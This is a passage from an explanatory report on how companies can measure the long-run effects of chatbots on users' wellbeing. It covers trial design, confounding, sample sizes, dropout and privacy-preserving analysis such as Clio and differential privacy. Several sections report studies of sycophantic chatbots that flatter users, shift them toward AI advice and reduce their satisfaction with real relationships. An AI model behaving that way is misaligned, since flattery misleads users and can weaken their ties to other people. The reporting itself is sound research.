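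An error of 0.05 SD matters little for a programme that raises incomes by 0.3 SD. But ranking changes usually shift wellbeing by less than 0.05 SD, and if chatbot updates are similar, the error could be larger than the effect. Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That doesn't work for the warmer persona, because the index left out a harm and was therefore too high. Bernard and colleagues also found no sign that the bias was smaller when the model predicted outcomes more accurately in the past data. So a company could forecast very well which users will be happy next year and still not know whether an update will make them happier.

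Chatbots also change too fast for much of the past data to stay relevant. To learn how satisfaction in week two relates to wellbeing after six months, a company needs data from people who started at least six months ago, often with a model it has since replaced. If the old model was blunt and the new one flatters, the same satisfaction score may mean something different. Workshop participants had this difficulty even with feeds, and generally agreed that an index learned from one class of experiment, such as changes to notifications, could be very misleading for another, such as changes to ranking.

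Long tests are also scarce. An index learned only from experiments needs at least as many experiments as it has short-run measures, and in practice many more. At the pace of OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, a company that ran a six-month test on every major update would need four years to start 20 tests. Teams also tend to stop tests early when a change is plainly good or plainly bad, so the tests that keep running are unusual, and a model learned from them may be unreliable for the changes that matter most.

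Testing single behaviours would produce evidence faster. A company could take one model and randomly vary how warm the chatbot is, how long its replies are, and whether it ends with a question. Each person would keep the same version of each behaviour throughout, and the company would survey them after two weeks and again after six months. Several such tests could run at once. The company would also learn more from them than from comparing two whole models, which differ in hundreds of ways.

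The largest companies have enough users to detect a small fall in wellbeing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.03 SD, a test needs about 17,400 survey answers for each version. If only 5% of people answer the final survey, the company would have to enrol about 350,000 people per version, or 700,000 for two versions. That is less than 0.1% of the 910 million weekly users reported for ChatGPT. A small company couldn't run a test on this scale. Even in a test this large, the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

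Athey and colleagues propose that researchers build a shared library of short-run measures that have correctly predicted long-run effects in several studies. A chatbot version might record whether a two-week drop in contact with friends had predicted lower wellbeing after six months, and for which models. Smaller companies could choose their early measures from the library, but they would still need to check that results from another company's chatbot held for their own.

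## Attributing changes in wellbeing to a chatbot

To check a forecast of long-run wellbeing, a company needs real long-run effects to compare it with. If a company surveys the same users in January and July and finds them lonelier in July, the chatbot may be the cause, but so may a change of season or a bad job market. Lonely people may also have been more willing to answer twice.

When a team asks whether its chatbot is responsible, it may be asking any of three questions, each of which needs a different comparison.

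| Question | Whom to compare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does using a chatbot change wellbeing? | People with a chatbot and similar people without one | Paying some users to stop for two weeks |
| Does one version change it more than another? | People using each version | Giving some people a flattering chatbot and others a neutral one |
| Which conversations are responsible? | People using the same version for different conversations | Asking some people to discuss their feelings and others politics |

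Comparing two versions of a chatbot doesn't show whether people benefit from using it at all. An update might be better for people than the previous version, even though they would be better off using neither.

### Lonely people may chat more

The easiest way to study the first question is to compare heavy users with light users, but this comparison can give the wrong answer even with perfect data. Imagine 1,000 lonely people and 1,000 who aren't lonely. Over the next few months, 600 of the lonely people and 200 of the others become heavy users of a chatbot. The chatbot cures the loneliness of 100 heavy users and has no effect on anyone else.

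| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 600 of 800 (75%) | 400 of 1,200 (33%) |
| Lonely at the end | 500 of 800 (63%) | 400 of 1,200 (33%) |

Heavy users of a chatbot can end up nearly twice as likely to be lonely as other users, even if the chatbot has helped 100 people and harmed nobody. This is reverse causation, because loneliness led people to chat more. Confounding is a related problem, in which something else, such as losing a job, causes both the loneliness and the heavy use.

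Measuring loneliness at the start fixes this invented example, but not the general problem. If someone's relationship ends halfway through the study, they may talk to the chatbot more and also finish the study lonelier, and their starting score can't account for the breakup.

Some findings from a randomized trial can still be only correlations. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a kind of topic. But people chose how long to talk, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to almost 28. Those who talked for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after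 the researchers allowed for their starting scores. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes this result as a correlation, because the time people spent was not randomized.

OpenAI also ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and surveyed some of the users. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) explains why the company wanted a trial as well. The company's logs lacked basic facts such as users' gender, voluntary surveys attract an unusual group, and the company couldn't tell ordinary users which features to use or what to talk about. The analysis found that emotional conversations were rare and concentrated in a small group, so an average over all users could easily hide the effects of those conversations.

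### Deliberate use and amount of use

Confounding can also make a chatbot look better than it is. In March 2026, Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users about their life satisfaction, sense of competence, self-understanding and relationships, and compared their answers with their actual use. *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) concludes that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude.

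*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that time spent in the Claude app, days of use and number of conversations had almost no correlation with any of the four measures. Heavier users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, were slightly more satisfied with life. Anthropic suggests that income might explain this, since people who earn more can better afford the tool and may also be happier for other reasons.

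The measure most closely tied to wellbeing was "intentionality", or how far people felt their use was a considered choice under their control. It correlated at 0.36 with self-understanding, 0.29 with relationships, 0.21 with competence and 0.17 with life satisfaction. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 13% of the variation in self-understanding between people.

The study doesn't show that a company would make anyone happier by encouraging deliberate use. People who already know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI. The two questionnaires also overlap, since one measures whether people rely on their own judgment and the other whether they control their use. The links with competence and life satisfaction weakened after Anthropic adjusted for some people's tendency to rate themselves highly on everything.

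Six months later, 624 of the participants answered again. Only their sense of competence had changed significantly, from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. It fell by 0.27 among people aged 18 to 24, three times the average. That would fit the theory that AI erodes skills, but September is also when many young people start a course or a job and feel less competent than they did in spring. The study had no comparison group of people who didn't use Claude, and it didn't test anyone's skills. Anthropic also found no evidence that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall.

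### Paying people to stop

A better way to learn how a product affects its existing users is to take it away from some of them at random. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues studied about 1,700 Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections. They paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks and compared them with users who kept theirs. Those who deactivated gained about an hour a day, spent some of it with friends and family, and saw their wellbeing rise by 0.09 standard deviations. Comparing heavy and light users, as many earlier studies had, would have suggested a far larger effect.

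A much bigger trial before the 2020 election found that six weeks without Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, compared with people who had stopped for only one week. For Instagram, the gain was 0.04 standard deviations. Giving up one of the world's most popular products for over a month had a small average effect, so researchers studying chatbots should expect to look for equally small effects.

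Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, used the same design with 625 American ChatGPT users in the summer of 2026. They randomly assigned 306 people to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The control group's short break made the two groups' experiences more similar, which should reduce participants' temptation to report what the researchers seemed to want. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of their conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection.

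Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the group without AI. Participants in that group also met more people in person and felt better supported, while their working hours didn't change significantly. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot. This suggests that even a perfectly accurate chatbot would reduce contact with other people, because its users have less reason to ask family or colleagues for help.

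Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. It may not have grown, because the margins of error are wide:

| When measured | Difference in loneliness | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| During the two weeks | −0.10 SD | −0.19 to −0.01 |
| Two weeks later | −0.16 SD | −0.30 to −0.03 |

The benefit may have lasted partly because people didn't fully return to their old habits. Those who had stopped for two weeks reported using AI less than the control group did. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them also suggested lower use, but the difference wasn't clear.

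The trial found no significant effect on mood or broader wellbeing, but it was too small to rule out an effect as large as Facebook's. The estimated gain in mood at follow-up was 0.08 SD, with a range of roughly −0.07 to +0.22.

There are other reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in and may have made a special effort to see friends. The study excluded anyone who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, which probably ruled out many people who depend on it. The effect of taking a chatbot away also isn't always the reverse of the effect of introducing it. Someone who has spent two years asking ChatGPT for help may need longer than two weeks to rebuild the habit of asking other people. Loneliness in fact fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, though the fall didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used it.

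### Comparing one chatbot with another

Most companies won't withdraw their chatbot, but they regularly choose between versions. For that decision they need a trial in which everyone has a chatbot and only its behaviour differs.

Kirk and colleagues' trial of warmer and colder chatbots is the most precise so far. After four weeks, the difference between the two groups of users was 0.00 SD in emotional health (range −0.05 to +0.05) and 0.04 SD in social health (range −0.02 to +0.10). A company could therefore be fairly confident that a month with a warmer persona, rather than a colder one, changes the average person's emotional health by no more than about 0.05 SD. The trial can't establish whether either persona is better than no chatbot.

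The MIT–OpenAI trial had no group without a chatbot either. Loneliness fell slightly over the month across all its conditions, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the time of year could explain that. People who spoke to the chatbot were slightly less lonely at the end than those who typed. This result is weaker than it seems, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, and the voices led people to talk for longer (up to 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text). Adjusting for something the chatbot has changed can bring back the confounding that randomization removed. For example, someone who typed for six minutes a day had less encouragement to do so than someone who spoke for six minutes, and may have been lonelier to begin with.

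A trial can also isolate one kind of behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues tested flattery this way in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, with 12 conversations over three weeks. The flattering chatbot shifted people towards AI for advice and left them less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral one did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 SD), although they spent as much time with other people as before. It made them feel almost as well understood as their friends and family did, which seems to have made those relationships less satisfying by comparison.

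This is stronger evidence against flattery than a single conversation can provide, but the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose topics where someone was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because flattery is most likely to matter there. They had also planned to treat social satisfaction as an exploratory measure. The only clear effect on their main measures, which included intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, was the shift towards asking AI for advice.

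For *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group.

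The advice briefly lowered people's wellbeing compared with talking about hobbies, perhaps because thinking about a problem is less enjoyable than thinking about a hobby. By the follow-up there was no difference. Only about 5% of participants dropped out, which makes this result more trustworthy. But both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show that chatbots have no effect. It also covered a single conversation and might have missed a small benefit. If its nine groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of the hobby group with everyone else would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.19 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

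### Why the results seem to disagree

Most of the apparent contradictions between these studies come from differences in what they compared. Heavy users were lonelier in one study and no worse off in another. Giving up AI increased contact with other people, but using a flattering chatbot didn't reduce it.

| Study | Who was compared with whom | Mood or general wellbeing | Social life |
|---|---|---|---|
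| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks without AI, one day without it | No clear difference | Less loneliness and more contact without AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering chatbot, neutral chatbot | No clear difference | Less satisfaction with flattery, same amount of contact |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm chatbot, cold chatbot | No difference above about 0.05 SD | No clear difference |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Advice, chat about hobbies | No lasting difference | – |
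| Fang and colleagues | Long daily use, short daily use (not randomized) | – | More loneliness with long use |
| Anthropic | Heavy use, light use (not randomized) | Almost no link | Almost no link |

A chatbot that replaces some conversations with friends may do so whether it flatters or stays neutral. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the flattering and neutral groups the same number of sessions, so comparing them would not show any loss of contact common to both. Detecting that loss requires a comparison with people who aren't using AI, which is how Zhao and colleagues found it.

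The findings on heavy use probably disagree mainly because the heavy users are different kinds of people. In the MIT–OpenAI trial, the volunteers who talked longest went far beyond the five minutes they were asked for, and some may have wanted company. Many of Anthropic's heaviest users are at work. Loneliness makes heavy use correlate with lower wellbeing in the trial, while having a good job may make it correlate with higher wellbeing among Anthropic's users.

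When wellbeing is measured also matters. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) found that people felt better immediately after talking to a chatbot than after writing in a journal, especially about negative subjects, but did not establish whether the improvement lasts. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships.

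The clearest lasting benefits come from chatbots built for a particular problem. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people who had one session with a chatbot designed to change how they thought about a breakup were still less distressed about it a month later than a control group. The difference was 0.26 SD among the 173 people who answered, smaller than after a week. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested the wellness app Flourish on American students for six weeks and found that it increased positive feelings but did not reduce negative ones. These results don't conflict with the null results for general-purpose chatbots, because the breakup trial recruited people with the problem its chatbot was built to treat and asked them about that problem.

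### How many answers a trial needs

Small effects need very large trials. For two groups of equal size, the number of survey answers needed from each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² = 15.68 / *d*²

where *d* is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The 2 is there because chance affects the average of both groups. If only 5% of people answer a survey, the company has to invite 20 times as many:

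| True effect | Answers per group | Invitations per group at a 5% response rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 392 | 7,840 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,568 | 31,360 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,272 | 125,440 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,200 | 784,000 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. By this formula, Zhao and colleagues should have had little chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD with 625 participants, and they had planned for an effect of 0.3. They detected it because they surveyed everyone before the trial and several times during it. Loneliness varies much more between people than it does within one person from week to week, so comparing people with their own earlier answers removes most of the noise. Even so, a trial with the same precision would detect a true effect of 0.10 SD only about 60% of the time, so a replication that found no effect would not be strong evidence that the first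 result was wrong.

A company can use the same trick by surveying people before it assigns them to a version. If the first and last answers have a correlation of *r*, the number needed becomes

*n* = 15.68 × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

With *r* at 0.7, detecting 0.05 SD takes about 3,200 final answers per group instead of 6,272. But the first survey reduces the number of invitations needed only if enough people also answer the last one. Suppose 5% answer the first survey. If 95% of those also answer the last, as in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the company needs about 67,000 invitations per group. If 28% do, as in Anthropic's study, it needs about 225,000, more than it would need without the first survey.

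Paying people to take part would help with both surveys, but people who sign up for paid studies may not use a chatbot the way others do. In the trials described here, participants often had set topics or a minimum conversation length.

### Dropout, updates and rival chatbots

Trials that last a few weeks keep most of their participants, but longer studies lose most of theirs. *Living with AI Companions* began with 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom 439 responded about a year later. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots, and the researchers kept them in the analysis with their use counted as zero. To account for the 743 who did not respond, the researchers used a statistical correction that estimates how likely each person was to return. The correction works only if they are right about how returning relates to wellbeing, which they can't check without data from the people who did not return.

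The greatest danger in a randomized trial is that different kinds of people drop out of each group. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, 85.9% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the control group. This is probably because the people who gave up AI could earn an $80 bonus for staying off it, while the control group could earn only $5.71.

Suppose giving up AI has no effect. For every 100 people in each group, 86 finish in the treatment group and 74 in the control group, so the control group is missing 12 people who would have stayed for the larger bonus. If loneliness had fallen by 0.5 SD more among those 12 than among the people who remained, perhaps because the 12 were busy with new friends, the trial would show a false benefit of 0.07 SD, most of the 0.10 SD the researchers reported. They reweighted the answers to allow for dropout and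 got similar results, but weights can correct only for measured differences. A company could avoid much of the problem by paying both groups the same for the final survey.

Changes in wellbeing are also hard to attribute when the chatbot is updated between surveys. Between Anthropic's two surveys, the share of conversations containing clearly sycophantic replies fell from 8% to 1% for women and from 2.6% to 0.5% for men. According to Huxiu, Anthropic attributes the drop partly to its work on the models. The people who answered in September were therefore judging their lives after using a noticeably different Claude. Without a control group, nobody can separate the effect of that change from the effects of other events over the summer.

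An update does less damage if it reaches both groups of a randomized trial at once, because the comparison stays fair. But the result is then an average over two models, one of which may no longer exist. Freezing the versions for six months would give a clearer result, but for a product that is out of date by the end. Freezing them could also be wrong, because a company that discovers that one version encourages impulsive acts, as OpenAI feared of its April 2025 update, has to fix it for everybody, even though that ends the experiment.

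Access to rival chatbots can make a chatbot's effect look smaller. If a company withdraws its chatbot from some users and they do half of their usual chatting elsewhere, an effect of 0.05 SD may appear as 0.025 SD. The trial would then need about 25,000 answers per group instead of 6,300. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by blocking rivals in the browser. They could also check whether participants had messaged ChatGPT from another device, but they relied on participants' own reports for other phone apps. Among participants who finished the two-week break, 81% kept to it fully.

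Whether switching to another chatbot counts as an error depends on the research question. A regulator who wants to know what AI does to people should try to prevent switching. A company deciding whether to change its own product may prefer to allow it, because in real life people who dislike the change will go elsewhere. It should then ask about other chatbots in its surveys, so that it doesn't mistake a rival's influence for its own.

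### From whole versions to single replies

The third question, which conversations are responsible, is the hardest to answer. It is also the one developers most want answered, because they train a chatbot by rewarding particular replies. People who discuss their problems with a chatbot often do worse than people who discuss their code, but they already had those problems when they started the conversations. In Anthropic's study, for example, men who used Claude more for emotional support rated themselves as less competent, but their insecurity could easily have come before the conversations.

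Assigning topics at random removes this doubt. Kirk and colleagues had some people talk about emotional and personal matters and others about British politics. After a month, the first group's emotional health was 0.06 SD worse than the second's. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier than people who could talk about anything, although the personal-topic group became less dependent on the chatbot. Neither result means that a company's chatbot should refuse to discuss feelings, because participants had to discuss them on schedule, whether or not they had anything on their minds.

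Kirk and colleagues also studied a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once. A month later, their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had discussed emotional matters every weekday, and worse than that of people who had discussed politics. So the emotional conversations may have done no harm and only replaced something better. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies.

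Measuring the effect of one reply, rather than a kind of conversation, is practically impossible. Suppose an update lowers wellbeing by 0.05 SD over six months, and a typical user has 200 conversations in that time. If each conversation contributes equally, each lowers wellbeing by 0.00025 SD. To detect that by changing a single conversation per person, a company would need about 250 million people in each group to answer questions about their wellbeing. Together, the two groups would be more than half of ChatGPT's reported 910 million weekly users.

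It may not be possible to divide the harm among individual replies. Suppose a user complains about her sister on three evenings, and each time the chatbot agrees that the sister is selfish. By the end of the week, the user has stopped answering her sister's calls. If any two of those replies would have been enough to cause this, changing one would have made no difference, so testing each reply separately would make all three look harmless. Earlier replies also affect which later conversations happen. If the chatbot had asked for the sister's side of the story on Monday, the user might never have asked for help with an angry message on Thursday.

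A company can avoid both difficulties by attributing changes in wellbeing to a policy, the machine learning term for the rule that determines how a system responds in every situation. For a chatbot, the policy is the model together with its written instructions. If the company randomly assigns each person to one of two policies for six months, the difference in wellbeing between the groups includes the effects of repeated replies, changed habits and conversations that only one policy led to. The company can measure this total effect without knowing how much each reply contributed.

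The drawback is that the company learns which policy is better for people but not why. It can narrow down the cause by testing a single behaviour in one kind of conversation. For instance, both versions could use the same model, but when a user describes a quarrel, one would always ask about the other person's point of view. Any difference in wellbeing would then come from that behaviour and its consequences.

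A test of how a chatbot responds to questions about quarrels should include only people likely to ask them. If one user in ten asks about quarrels and the new behaviour improves wellbeing by 0.05 SD for them alone, the average gain across all users is 0.005 SD, and the company would need about 627,000 answers per group. If it enrols only people who asked about a quarrel in the month before the test, it needs about 6,300 per group. It has to choose them by what they did before the test began. If it instead selected people who mentioned a quarrel during the test, the two groups might not be comparable, because one version could have caused more quarrels or made people less willing to talk about them.

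## Following users over time while protecting their privacy

Measuring long-run welfare requires linking information about the same person over months, but the simplest way to protect people's privacy is to keep that information separate. For example, a company that wants to enrol only people who asked its chatbot about a quarrel last month has to know who asked. To find out months later whether those people are lonelier, it has to link their survey answers to the record of who asked. Some studies also need outside records, such as a student's grades.

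Following users over time puts their privacy at greater risk with chatbots than with feeds, because chats reveal more than clicks do. Even with names removed, a few months of conversations can identify someone by mentioning a job, an illness and a town that together fit only one person.

A company can avoid much of the problem by collecting less. To compare two versions of a chatbot, it needs to know which version each person had and how they answered the surveys, but it doesn't need their conversations. To pick out people who asked about a quarrel, it needs one more yes-or-no fact about each person. It needs more from the chats only when it wants to know what the chatbot did or to find problems nobody thought to ask about. The table lists its main options.

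| Method | What the company joins together | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of many conversations | Nothing across conversations | Which requests and problems are common | Whether any one person is changing |
| Automatic labels on accounts | One user's labels over months | Whether a user's conversations change | Why they change |
| Consenting panel | Chats, surveys and outside records | How conversations relate to later life | How people who refused are doing |
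| Computation on phones or in sealed hardware | The same records, out of staff's sight | Averages chosen in advance | Surprises and very small groups |

### Summaries of many conversations

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to describe conversations in bulk without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain the main steps:

1. Claude answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
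2. Software groups similar answers into clusters and discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
3. Claude writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. Claude checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

If a woman asks how to live with her husband's drinking, Clio might put her chat in a cluster called "Advice about a partner's alcohol use", and analysts would see only the summary and totals. In a test on almost 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

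These protections apply when Anthropic studies general patterns of use. When it looks for abuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and can trace results to individual accounts. Only a few authorized staff may see these results. Users' privacy therefore depends on the company's internal rules as well as on the software.

Clio's summaries can't follow a person over time. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations and found that 2.9% were emotional or personal. Users' language became slightly more positive from the first three messages of a conversation to the last three. But the researchers looked only at groups of conversations, and acknowledged that they could hardly study emotional dependence without data on individuals over time.

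Suppose 100 people each have ten companionship conversations in January. By June, 80 of them have stopped and the other 20 have 50 each. The cluster contains 1,000 conversations in both months, although 20 people now turn to the chatbot five times as often.

### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In 2026 Anthropic opened the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, to three outside groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only clusters and counts, not the chats. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude, but otherwise had no say in what they published.

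Because nobody could read the conversations, the researchers had trouble telling whether Claude had understood a question. They first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories with Claude's users, who make different kinds of requests. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected a wording error.

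Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a flaw in every conversation, Claude will find one. Claude may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". The 2024 accuracy tests covered questions about a conversation's topic, but not judgments about the chatbot's behaviour or the user's emotions. That is a serious gap for welfare research, including the Oxford group's study of how people feel while using Claude.

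Each study used a new random sample, so none could follow the same people. Anthropic says it would reconsider its privacy assessment if it ever supported research that follows people over time. It judges anonymity by three tests from draft European guidelines: nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer anything specific about them. A six-month record of one user's chats and survey answers is linked by design, so removing the name makes it safer but will rarely make it anonymous.

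Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they identified none. However, *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker can extract private details despite layered protections of this kind. The test used a local copy of Clio and artificial medical chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. Annamalai and colleagues disagree and argue that the tool needs a formal privacy guarantee.

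### Labels attached to accounts

Unlike Clio, OpenAI's study of emotional ChatGPT use kept results for individual users. It used a language model to run 25 automatic classifiers, each for a question such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. According to OpenAI, the process returned only the labels and kept no conversation content.

The company tied these labels to internal user IDs, which let it follow heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* reports results for about 6,000 of them. For each user who had used voice mode on at least 14 days, the researchers fitted trend lines to the daily share of conversations showing each emotional sign. Most lines were flat or falling, but they rose for a small group of users whom clusters could not have revealed.

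The labels couldn't show whether the rise came from the chatbot or from something in the users' lives. Linking surveys to labels helped a little, but only about 400 people had usable data for both.

With automatic labelling, no stranger has to read users' chats, but the labels are still sensitive. A record showing that user 48213 sounds lonely in 60% of conversations reveals a lot about that person, even though it quotes none of their chats. A company should store the labels apart from names and email addresses, limit who can link the two, and set a date for deleting the labels.

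### Panels that agree to more

The OpenAI researchers wrote that people should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional wellbeing. This standard is demanding because an ordinary A/B test of a warmer persona could also affect users' wellbeing, and companies usually run such tests without asking users.

In a trial with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI researchers gave participants separate ChatGPT accounts and got their explicit consent to analyse individual data. They recruited 2,539 people and paid $100 to each of the 981 who finished. A panel like this can link each participant's chats to their survey answers and, with further consent, to records such as grades or medical visits.

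Outside researchers can build panels without the company's help, because ChatGPT users can obtain their own histories. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested theirs under European data-protection law and donated them along with survey answers. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) used histories exported by paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Researchers can use donated histories to study months of past use immediately, but they can't get survey answers that nobody collected at the time.

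Some small studies link surveys to chat messages. In *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?*, Wang, Li and colleagues matched surveys from 168 people to 19,930 messages. A company can also link surveys to use without showing anyone the chats. Anthropic's terms for user interviews, for example, allow it to combine a person's answers with privacy-preserving summaries of their Claude use, and to compare the same person's interviews over time.

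### People who say no

People who share their chats may differ from those who refuse. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 237 Character.AI users donated their chats, while others only answered the survey. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. People with higher wellbeing were less likely to donate.

As with surveys, differences like these can badly distort an estimate. If 10% of users are strongly attached to a chatbot and are three times as likely as other users to share their chats, they will make up 25% of the panel.

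The bias isn't always large. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found a median of 0.252 ChatGPT conversations a day among donors and 0.259 among non-donors. But both groups came from already selected, established users, so the comparison doesn't measure how either group differs from people who would never join such a study.

*AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may hesitate to share chats even when researchers remove identifying details and the AI provider retains nothing. They may fear being judged as well as being identified.

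Asking users for less data should bring in more participants. A company could let people answer surveys without sharing their chats, or share labels for their chats but not the text. *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026) reports a Swiss experiment in which some participants could choose how much data to donate, for what purpose, where researchers would store it and for how long.

Statistical methods can correct part of the remaining bias. *The Rise of AI Companions* used a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and then adjusts for unmeasured traits that affect both donation and wellbeing. The correction is most convincing when something changes people's willingness to donate without otherwise affecting their wellbeing. A company could create such a change by randomly varying how much it offers people to donate.

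Suppose 10% of people offered $5 donate, and these donors' average loneliness is 2.4 on a four-point scale. Among people offered $20, 20% donate and the donors' average is 2.2. If everyone who would accept $5 would also accept $20, the extra donors must average 2.0. More reluctant people are less lonely in this example, so those who refused even $20 may be less lonely still. The larger payment should still be low enough that people short of money feel able to refuse it.

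In an experiment, the company should ask for consent before assigning anyone to a version. If it asks afterwards, users of a warmer chatbot may trust the company more and agree more often, which would make the two groups different. When consent comes first, the comparison is fair among those who agreed, although the effect on everyone else could be larger or smaller.

### Keeping the data out of sight

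Federated analytics analyses raw data on people's own devices and sends back only combined results (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*). It protects chats less than information that has never left the phone, because most chatbot companies already hold chats on their servers. For example, with permission, a phone could count its owner's calls to friends before and after a chatbot update, and the company would receive only the average change for each version.

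Google has a related system for its Recorder app, described in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025). If a user opts in, their phone encrypts transcripts and specifies which programs may decrypt them. A language model then sorts the transcripts by topic inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to keep even Google from seeing the data. The system releases only totals with random noise added. Outsiders can inspect the code, but the hardware has known weaknesses.

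A chatbot company could use the same arrangement to join each person's surveys and labels, work out how they had changed over six months, and release only the average for each version of the chatbot. The company would have to decide in advance what to calculate. If an average looked strange, analysts couldn't open a few conversations to find out why.

### What the noise hides

The noise in Google's totals provides differential privacy, a formal limit on how much a result can depend on any one record. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A randomized procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *x* and *x*′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results *E*,

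Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, adding or removing one record can make a result at most about 1.65 times as likely, so someone who sees the result learns little about that record.

Suppose a company publishes the average answer to a question about loneliness on a scale from 1 to 5. The number of people, *n*, is public. Changing one person's answer from 1 to 5 moves the average by 4/*n*. The company can hide this by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, with an SD of

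√2 × 4 / (*n*ε)

The table uses ε = 0.5. For comparison, it also gives the ordinary sampling error if people's answers have an SD of 1.

| People in the group | Most one person can move the average | SD of the added noise | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.100 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The noise hardly matters with 600 people, but with 40 it is larger than the sampling error, and the two together could easily hide a half-point rise in loneliness. If those 40 are the users most attached to the chatbot, the privacy protection makes it hard to detect harm to the people the company most needs to check on. The company could recruit more people like them, or ask the 40 to consent to a separate study with restricted access.

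Following people over time requires more noise. The change between two answers can range from −4 to +4, which doubles the noise needed in an average change. Repeated releases also weaken privacy because, under the simplest accounting, their ε values add up. Twelve monthly averages at ε = 0.5 each have a combined ε of 6. Keeping the total at 0.5 would take 12 times as much noise in each month's average, an SD of 0.23 even with 600 people. More careful accounting can reduce the extra noise but not eliminate it.

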